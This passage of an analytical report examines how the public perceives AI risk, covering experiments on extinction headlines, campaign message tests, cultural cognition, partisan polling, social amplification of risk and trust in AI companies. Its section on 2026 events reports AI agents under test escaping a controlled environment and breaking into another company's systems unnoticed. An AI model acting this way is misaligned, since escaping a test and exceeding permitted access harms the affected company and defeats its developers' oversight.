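Participants in the first and third experiments then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second and third rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

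| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made present harms seem less important. The main exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. Judging by its p-value, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one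 is possible.

In the first experiment, headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. This result fits with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too. But the control group had read nothing about AI, so any alarming article about AI might have had the same effect.

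In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. But the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact do not measure worry. Participants thought present harms were more likely and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they could still have worried more about extinction. They rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present ones, although the end of humanity would be far worse than biased software. This looks like scope insensitivity, but a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to express such a difference.

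The experiments also could not detect a loss of attention, because every participant had to rate present harms. In ordinary life, a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less space for a story about a biased hiring system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. Researchers could look for these effects by checking whether research grants or parliamentary questions about present harms declined as those about extinction increased.

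### A contest between campaign messages

Hoes and Gilardi tested what people believe after reading about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act. They are advocates who want public pressure for stronger AI regulation, including measures against extinction. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already surveyed the public about AI and identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. The researchers say early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to come last, though they did have an interest in finding themes for a campaign.

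In October 2025, before public concern rose in 2026, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. For each question, they picked the messages that gave the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers could then score each message by how often participants picked it as most or least compelling.

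Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This method ranks messages well but cannot show how well any of them works. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all of them would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. Participants also said what would move them to act, but nobody checked whether they acted. With only three messages on each theme, one poor message can lower the average. This happened to the mental health theme, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real" did badly. The results therefore suggest that campaigners should prefer messages about jobs to these three about extinction, but they do not show that warnings about extinction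 have no effect.

The test also doesn't show why extinction came last. Besides exponential growth bias, Trippenbach and colleagues blame the lack of any personal connection to the danger. They cite the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But people may remember a message without being moved by it. A simpler explanation is that many participants thought extinction unlikely or doubted that a petition could prevent it. The researchers themselves note that most people consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. They also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

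### Avoiding thoughts of death

Their other explanation is that people avoid messages about extinction because they do not want to think about dying. It comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about an unpleasant topic such as dental pain. Later, everyone rates two essays, one that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic author more strongly.

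A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 experiments and found a fairly large average effect. But small samples and selective publication can inflate such averages, as they did in research on nudges. In *Many Labs 4*, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of the classic experiments at more than a dozen American laboratories, with over 1,500 participants. They found no effect, even where experts on the theory had advised on the procedure. Pyszczynski and two other researchers objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and argued that the effect appeared when those laboratories were excluded. The effect is therefore too uncertain to support a confident explanation of anything else.

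Even if the effect is real, it would not show that people ignore warnings of extinction, because preferring a patriotic essay is very different from rejecting a message about AI. Defending one's values could also lead to action, since someone who values protecting children might respond to a reminder of death by supporting stricter rules.

The message test offers little support for this explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality, which need not mention death. Children were one of the strongest themes, and participants in focus groups on that theme repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as having successfully mobilised the public. They say the danger felt real because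 many viewers remembered the Second World War. That may be so, but those memories would also have made it harder to avoid thinking about death.

Campaigners could test the explanation by comparing two messages about equally severe and likely outcomes. One would say that AI might kill everyone, and the other that AI might permanently take control of the world from humans without killing anyone. If thoughts of death are the obstacle, the second message should persuade more people to act. If it fails as badly as the first, the obstacle is probably something else, such as disbelief.

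## Cultural cognition and political identity as a rival explanation

People's values and the views of those around them may affect whether they believe a warning. If so, the same warning will alarm some groups and not others, and a bias that all humans share cannot fully explain attitudes to AI risk. The best-known theory of this kind is cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group.

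### Why values might shape beliefs about danger

Legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues built the theory of cultural cognition on the work of anthropologist Mary Douglas. They place people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, in which rank and roles are fixed, to equality. The other runs from individualism, in which people look after themselves, to communitarianism, in which society looks after its members.

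Kahan and Rejeski (2009) explain in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that people more easily believe behaviour is good for society when they admire it than when they despise it. Individualists admire commerce and industry, so they tend to doubt environmental and technological dangers that would justify restricting business. Egalitarians tend to blame industry for inequality, so they readily believe it is also dangerous.

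A person can benefit from sharing their group's belief even if the belief is false. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues might shun him for worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who would lose friends by calling it a hoax. Neither can change the climate by holding the right opinion, so being wrong does them almost no harm, while disagreeing with their peers may harm them a lot. But if everyone forms beliefs this way, a society may fail to act on a real danger.

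### Nanotechnology: information that divided people

In December 2006, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* reports that about 1,500 of them read only a short definition. Of this group, 81% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before, yet 89% gave an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks.

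The other 350 or so first read one paragraph about benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one about risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| | Definition only | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
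| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

As the theory predicts, the information moved the two groups in opposite directions, but each moved by only 0.16 points, and the overall average did not change. Before people read the information, their values were barely related to their opinions. Judging by the published coefficients, hierarchy and individualism each explained less than 0.2% of the variation in opinion that other factors left unexplained. Prior knowledge explained about 8%, and a general good or bad feeling about nanotechnology explained 11%.

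People who already knew more about nanotechnology were more favourable to it, which suggested that support would grow as knowledge spread. The published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls this the familiarity hypothesis. In the experiment, information did not make people more favourable on average, which counts against the hypothesis. People who like new technology may read more about it, which could also help explain why people who know more about AI often like it more.

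Kahan and Rejeski describe two related experiments. In the first, participants tended to agree with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. When experts of every outlook appeared on both sides, participants' views converged. In the second, when the researchers emphasised consumer goods, people with pro-business values saw greater benefits and people with egalitarian and communitarian values saw greater risks. Emphasising the use of nanotechnology to monitor pollution reversed the pattern.

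The second result makes the theory harder to apply to AI. People may think of AI as a way for companies to replace workers or for governments to watch citizens, and these uses should worry different groups. Until researchers know which uses people have in mind, the theory does not clearly predict who will be more afraid.

### Climate change and the most numerate

The 2012 study tested whether people underestimate climate change because they know little science or rely on mental shortcuts. In a representative sample of 1,540 Americans, hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 out of 10 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. If shortcuts caused the low ratings, people better at science and mathematics should have been more concerned, and the gap between the two groups should have been smaller among them.

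Kahan and colleagues found that as ability rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the most able were the most divided. They concluded that skilled reasoners are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away the rest. But ability explains only about 1% of the variation in concern within each group, so the large gap between the groups exists among people of low and high ability alike.

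A later experiment by Kahan's team, in which participants interpreted a table of results about gun control, seemed to show skilled people misusing their skill. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an invented example of such a table. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better.

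In Kahan's experiment, numerate people did better than others only when the correct answer suited their politics. Psychologists call this motivated numeracy. The finding became famous because it implied that teaching people to reason would increase political division.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the motivated numeracy finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. Such results can be hard to classify. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and reported reproducing motivated numeracy, but the most numerate participants were not more polarised. Stagnaro's team counts a later version of this work among the failures.

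Kahan and a colleague objected that failed replications might have used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had accepted as suitable, using gun control and four other divisive topics. More numerate people outperformed less numerate people by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, political bias seemed weaker among the more numerate, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

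But participants were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political side. The evidence therefore supports a modest bias towards the group's view, but not the claim that this bias is strongest in clever people.

### Prior beliefs without loyalty

People may also judge evidence by what they already believe, without any wish to protect an identity. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is dangerous, and Bill thinks there is a 10% chance. Both are about to read a report, and each thinks its author is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who picks an answer by tossing a coin. The report says AI is dangerous. By the rules of probability, Ana should now be 64% confident that the author is an expert, and Bill only 17%. Bill's doubt follows correctly from his earlier beliefs, though an observer might accuse him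 of dismissing unwelcome evidence.

*Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) tried to separate the influence of beliefs from that of party loyalty. Americans rated arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Some had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little chance to reason. Participants who could think freely gave ratings more in line with their earlier beliefs about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, thinking did not increase the influence of party.

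This objection does not rule out a role for identity, because people may have taken their earlier beliefs from their group. Stagnaro and colleagues still found an advantage of about eight points for politically welcome answers after controlling for prior beliefs. Prior beliefs also cannot easily explain the nanotechnology result if people reason as Ana and Bill do, because two equally trustworthy reports on opposite sides should cancel out and leave both of their views unchanged. However, people may have learned from the paragraphs what kind of thing nanotechnology was, and someone who already distrusted industrial chemicals could then reasonably distrust it too.

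### How American opinion on AI divided

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Liberals went from being three points less likely than conservatives to be concerned to 17 points more likely, almost entirely because more liberals became concerned.

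The table compares these results with polls on other questions. The figures on daily life come from the Pew Research Center, as reported by Tech Brew (2025). The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Attitude | Date | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 and 2023 | about 15 points lower | about 15 points higher |
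| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned about a technology ending humanity | early 2026 | 46% | 37% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| AI risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

A poll of 1,000 adults might include about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, so the gap between them has a margin of error of roughly eight points. A 17-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the three-point gap in 2023 may be due to chance. The questions also measure different things. A reader noted in the 2023 online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* that YouGov's question about the end of humanity mixes probability with worry. Liberals may therefore have raised their estimates, or they may feel worse about the same odds.

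If a bias is universal, people who receive the same information should react in similar ways. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern about AI rose among liberals but not among conservatives. If frightening examples of AI had become easier for everyone to recall, concern should have risen in both groups. Optimism bias does not explain why liberals would lose it and conservatives would keep it. A universal bias could still contribute if liberals saw more frightening news, but the difference in news would then explain the gap.

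Cultural cognition fits the 2026 figures better. Liberals tend to be more egalitarian and communitarian than conservatives, so we would expect them to worry more about a technology that large companies control. The nanotechnology experiment also suggests that groups with similar opinions can come to disagree as they learn more.

But the theory fits the earlier polls badly. Most people applying it would have expected Republicans to worry less about AI from the start, but in 2021 and 2023 they worried more. Rafe and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, also describe conservatives as more apprehensive about AI. A supporter could reply that AI had no political meaning yet, or that conservatives associated it with surveillance or liberal technology companies. Either reply may be right, but because the theory can explain a gap in either direction after the fact, it needs independent evidence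 of what AI meant to each group at the time.

The political division is also still modest. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, group membership explains only about 3% of the variation in who is concerned about AI ending humanity. In a simple bell-curve model, the gap between the groups is about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap on climate change in the 2012 study was about 1.25 standard deviations, but its groups were defined by their values and may differ more sharply than liberals and conservatives do.

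The parties mostly agree about other harms. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, including large majorities in both parties. If group values determined attitudes to AI in general, these concerns should have divided people too.

### Following the party in power

People may take their opinions from party leaders regardless of their own deeper values. President Trump's administration has made AI development a priority, and Trump dismissed fears about jobs in an interview with NBC News, according to The Greek Courier (2026). This may have made Republicans who trust him less willing to worry about AI and Democrats who distrust him more willing.

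This explanation fits the reversal better than fixed values do. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life in 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, but the gap had disappeared by 2025, under a Republican. However, politicians in both parties have promoted AI, and many other things changed over the same years. Liberals may also trust AI companies less than conservatives do, or follow news that covers AI's dangers more.

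Researchers could separate the effects of values and party cues by showing people the same statement in favour of rapid AI development and randomly attributing it to a Republican leader, a Democratic leader or nobody. Democrats should become less worried when a Democrat makes the statement if cues matter most, but the name should make little difference if values do. A future Democratic president who promoted AI would provide another test, because the gap between the parties should then shrink or reverse if cues matter most.

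### Values, trust and ideology in the same study

To compare these explanations, researchers need to measure several of them in the same people. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 graduate students in computing in spring 2021. It measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and "techno-skepticism", and asked about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. All four measures helped predict attitudes.

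Techno-scepticism was a strong predictor of support for using AI, but this does little to explain why people feel as they do about AI. One of the statements used to measure techno-scepticism was "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*), and someone who agrees with that will probably feel uncomfortable about AI too. Individualism and egalitarianism are better tests of cultural cognition because the questions that measure them do not mention technology.

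Palm's May 2024 survey of 1,330 Americans examined party alongside more specific beliefs. The researchers identify experience with tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, gender, and whether people prefer caution or unrestricted innovation as key factors in concern about AI. The survey predates the large partisan gap of 2026, so party may matter more now.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares perceived risk, trust and ideology as predictors of people's preferences about AI regulation, using 14,239 observations. In one model, the coefficients were 0.63 for seeing AI as a high risk, 0.13 for high trust in technology firms and 0.09 for being on the left. In another, they were 0.53, 0.26 and 0.17, respectively. The coefficient for being on the right was not statistically significant in either model.

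Perceived risk therefore looks several times as important as ideology, but this comparison can understate ideology's influence. If left-wing people want regulation only because their politics makes them see AI as risky, a model that holds perceived risk constant would show no effect of ideology, even though ideology was the original cause. These coefficients also do not measure how much of the variation in support for regulation each factor explains. They suggest that people of different politics who see the same level of risk want similar rules, but they cannot show why people see different levels of risk.

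### Evidence from other countries

American politics alone cannot explain the changes in concern about AI, because concern has risen elsewhere too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain in September 2026. A shared cause, such as news about AI or progress in the technology, could have raised concern in Britain and among American liberals, while something specific to American politics held it down among American conservatives.

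Research on COVID-19 suggests that political division may vary by country and over time. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* reports that in the United States, political identity became a stronger predictor of false beliefs than reasoning skill, but only after the early part of the pandemic. This did not happen in Britain. Even in the United States, trust in the news media predicted false beliefs more consistently than ideology or party did.

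National culture may also matter. In a study of about 10,000 people in 20 countries, Dong and other researchers found that fears of AI in six occupations, such as doctor and judge, varied between cultures. This counts against the idea that a universal bias determines how much people fear AI. But differences between countries may also reflect people's experience with doctors, judges or AI, and they cannot show that people adopt beliefs to fit in with a group within their own country.

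### Identity as a bias diagnosis

The claim that liberals fear AI, or that conservatives dismiss it, to protect their identity is a diagnosis of bias, so it has to meet the same five conditions as a diagnosis of availability or optimism bias.

We can't tell from the gap between liberals and conservatives which group is misjudging the risk. Liberals may have responded sensibly to new evidence in 2026 while conservatives ignored it, or liberals may have overreacted while conservatives stayed calm for good reasons. On climate change, Kahan's team could compare both groups' views with a scientific consensus, but experts disagree widely about extinction from AI. And if we judge a belief by whether it serves a person's interests instead of whether it is true, a belief that helps them keep their friends may not be an error.

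The effect is reasonably well supported, since people in the large replication did better when the answer suited their politics. But that replication used tables of figures on established controversies such as gun control and taxation. The effect does not always appear, even on divisive subjects. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans in a similar test with 1,114 people. To show that the effect carries over to AI, researchers would need to repeat the task with data about AI, such as whether accidents rose or fell at companies that adopted it, and measure participants' earlier beliefs.

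Identity also pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so it better explains why Americans disagree than why the country as a whole might be too worried or too calm. Its influence depends on what people would lose by disagreeing with their friends. The refinery worker in Oklahoma City may have good reason to keep quiet about climate change, but a conservative who fears that AI will end humanity shares that fear with 44% of other conservatives.

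## Media, events and trust: the social amplification of AI risk

Concern about AI varies over time as well as between political groups. To explain changes over time, researchers often look at news events and the people who interpret them. Media, institutions and groups can raise or lower public concern about a hazard, a process called the social amplification of risk.

### From an accident to public alarm

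In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes alarm the public and do great economic damage. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The radiation probably killed nobody, but the accident led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power.

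Few people witness an accident like this, so most learn about it from scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners or friends. Kasperson and colleagues call these sources amplification stations. Each one passes on only some of the information and adds its own interpretation. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, and when reports are dramatic or bring frightening images to mind. During the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

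People then consider what the event implies about the future, which the researchers call its signal value. A train crash can kill many people without causing widespread alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory has a higher signal value if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

The public response can have secondary effects far from the original event. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%, although French rivals had at first expected to benefit. The response can also increase the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

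The same process can reduce concern, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. They thought the public paid too little attention to smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody can attend to every hazard. Everyday experience can also reassure people, as it does drivers, and this may be happening with AI. Heavy users worried about AI less in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), but people who already liked AI may have used it more.

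Some experimental evidence suggests that concern can grow as information spreads. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain and amplified the risk as they did so. This effect would not appear in an experiment that tested one person alone.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how a belief can spread through an availability cascade. As people express the belief, it becomes more prominent in public discussion and seems more plausible, so more people express it. Some people know little about the subject and adopt the belief because others seem to hold it (an informational cascade). Others express it to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think (a reputational cascade).

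Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a dump that contained more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In the late 1970s, local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. One resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door to organise protests and urged her neighbours to report every suspected symptom. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately publicise a risk in this way "availability entrepreneurs". Scientists who doubted the danger had little influence, and people who questioned the alarming data faced fierce criticism. Governments agreed to relocate more than 900 families, and Congress created Superfund, a national programme to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein cite later studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

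Kasperson and colleagues wanted their 1988 framework to cover every influence on the response to a hazard, including its effects on insurance costs and other industries. Kuran and Sunstein concentrate on how people influence one another, and they are more willing to call the resulting beliefs mistaken.

A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein write that availability campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. They also think joining an informational cascade can be rational, because someone who knows little about a danger can learn from others. In *Availability Cascades*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen calls their theory the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. He introduces it with a quotation from H. L. Mencken about politicians who frighten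 the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. The quotation leaves out the theory's more favourable side.

A critic who blames a cascade for concern about AI would have to show that people are copying one another. If a million people read about the same accident and each becomes more worried, their opinions change together without any cascade. For a reputational cascade, the critic would also need evidence that people exaggerate their concern in public. Pollsters could test this by asking the same question in an anonymous questionnaire and a live interview. If social pressure matters, people should express more concern to the interviewer.

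### A theory that fits every outcome

Social amplification can seem to explain whatever happens. If concern rises after an accident, the explanation is that the media and other groups amplified the risk. If concern falls, they attenuated it, and if nothing changes, the two effects cancelled out. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that they had only a "fledgling conceptual framework" and did not know whether it would ever predict public reactions.

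A later study of 128 hazard events, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, found that amplification substantially influenced their social and economic effects. But it also found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. That counts against the idea that the media can create alarm about anything, and it suggests that researchers might be able to predict some reactions.

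The word "amplification" also seems to imply a true level of risk, though Kasperson and colleagues (1988) write that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. Yet they set out to explain why the public reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor, which is a puzzle only if the experts are right. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) starts from the same puzzle. The 1988 paper also argues that experts underestimate the total harm when they ignore secondary effects, so public concern may sometimes correct an expert assessment.

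Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring amplification. If news coverage leads a reader to put the risk at 3% this century, it has amplified the risk relative to the superforecasters' estimate but attenuated it relative to Hubinger's.

### Opinion before and after the events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had escaped a controlled test and that neither company knew about the break-in at first. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Hubinger's estimate also made the news. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling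 for slower development and more oversight.

These events fit the 1988 account of what alarms people. The break-in involved a new technology that its makers had failed to control, and experts disagreed publicly about the danger. Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations "in conscience" among events with high signal value, because people may conclude that managers are hiding the risks. Someone applying the framework in advance would probably have expected concern to rise sharply.

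Only surveys that repeat the same questions can show whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind about AI. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare, because most surveys provide a single snapshot. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival is one of these snapshots, so it can't show a change in opinion.

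Quinnipiac repeated a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The March figure comes from Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and the September figure from the Quinnipiac University Poll. Quinnipiac also repeated questions about AI in education (Quinnipiac University, 2026) and jobs (Quinnipiac University trend tables, 2026). Ipsos asks about AI's effect on society for Reuters. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the figures on concern and excitement. The earlier result on concern about AI ending the human race comes from YouGov (2023), and the later one is a YouGov result published by MarketingProfs.

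| Answer to a repeated question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Events between the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Break-in and resignation |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Resignation |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Neither |
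| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) | Neither |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) | Neither |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Neither |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race | 43% (November 2023) | 36% (late 2024) | Neither |

The largest rises in the table all happened before the break-in. In Quinnipiac's daily-life question, the only one here with polls before and after both events, the share expecting more harm than good fell by two points. Given sampling error alone, the true change could be anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two, so a large increase is unlikely.

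The Reuters/Ipsos result was the highest since the series began in March, but the rise from August was only three points. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about four. A record in such a short series is also weak evidence that opinion changed. If opinion never changed and Ipsos polled monthly, the seventh result would still be the highest about one time in seven.

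Marketplace reported in October that fears about AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey for the first time, with AI "harming the political process" third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. The researchers had collected the data in the spring, before the break-in and the resignation, so the results were not a response to those events. A fear can also rise in a ranking because other fears have declined.

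The events may still have affected fear of extinction. A person may become more afraid of losing control of AI and still expect it to help with shopping and homework, so Quinnipiac's question about daily life could easily miss the change. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is more relevant. As shown earlier, concern rose among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives. However, concern was already rising in 2025 (YouGov, 2025), so the events of 2026 cannot explain the whole increase.

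That series also shows that concern about extinction can fall while AI improves. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By late 2024, 36% were. Pew's measure of general concern stayed almost level over the same period. Some people may have stopped worrying about extinction because the news had turned to other topics, or because they had used chatbots for two years without seeing anything that frightened them.

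A rise in concern after an event does not show that news coverage caused it, because people may also hear about the event from friends or notice changes in their own work. Researchers would need to count news stories to separate these explanations. Opinion may also be slow to change. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in an annual survey of 32 countries, opinions are changing more slowly than the technology.

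### Vivid stories and real evidence

People who became more worried in September 2026 may have reacted to a vivid story, but they had also received new evidence. If AI agents can escape a test and break into another company, developers have less control over them than many people assumed. A researcher who leaves a well-paid job over safety may know something the public does not.

How much such evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be if AI were safe. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She thinks there is a 90% chance that some researcher will resign in protest if it is dangerous, and a 60% chance if it is not, because AI companies employ many people with different views. After one resignation, she should raise her estimate to about 14%.

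Now suppose she reads ten articles about the same resignation and treats each as independent evidence of the same strength. Her estimate would rise to about 86%. She would be counting one fact ten times, which is a mistake even if AI turns out to be dangerous. This is one way heavy coverage can lead people to overreact to a real event. An informational cascade can produce the same error if people count a hundred worried neighbours as a hundred separate reasons to worry, although all of them heard the same story.

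People can also make the opposite error and ignore evidence, either by dismissing the break-in because it sounds like a film or by assuming that they can learn nothing from an accident without deaths. Even people who respond correctly may change their minds by very different amounts, because the break-in is better evidence that companies can lose control of AI agents than that AI will cause human extinction.

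We cannot tell from the polls whether vividness or evidence had more influence on concern. Concern driven by vividness might jump after dramatic news and fade as coverage declined, while concern based on evidence should last until people learned something reassuring. But people may also forget good evidence, and repeated vivid stories could sustain an unjustified fear.

An experiment could test whether people respond to evidence or to dramatic coverage by giving each participant one of four accounts of an AI agent that breaks into a company. The account would be either dramatic or dry, and the agent would either act against its instructions or follow a tester's instruction to attack that company. People who respond to evidence should worry more about losing control when the agent disobeyed, however dry the account. If the dramatic style affects their worry more than the agent's disobedience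 does, that would support the charge of bias.

### Trust in AI companies

Most people cannot inspect an AI model or repeat a company's safety tests, so their opinion of the risk depends partly on whom they believe. The September Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

Distrust can be a sensible response to a company's assurances. Suppose a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 90% of the time if it was not. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate only to about 51% after hearing the company's statement. The statement carries little information because the company would probably have made it even if the model were unsafe. People can notice this without understanding the technology if they know that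 the company profits when they believe it.

A warning from an employee who resigns can be more informative, because the speaker gives up a salary. But safety researchers may have been unusually worried to begin with, and a public resignation can also bring attention.

Trust also depends on competence. An honest company can give false assurances if it does not know what its systems are doing. At first, OpenAI did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people a reason to doubt the company's control over its agents, even if they believed everything it later said.

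A person who stops believing a company's assurances has lost a reason to feel safe, but has learned little about how dangerous AI is or how likely it is to cause extinction. If people reject everything AI companies publish, they will also reject accurate results that should reassure them. They can partly avoid this by relying on testers the companies do not control, which may be one reason so many Americans support independent safety standards.

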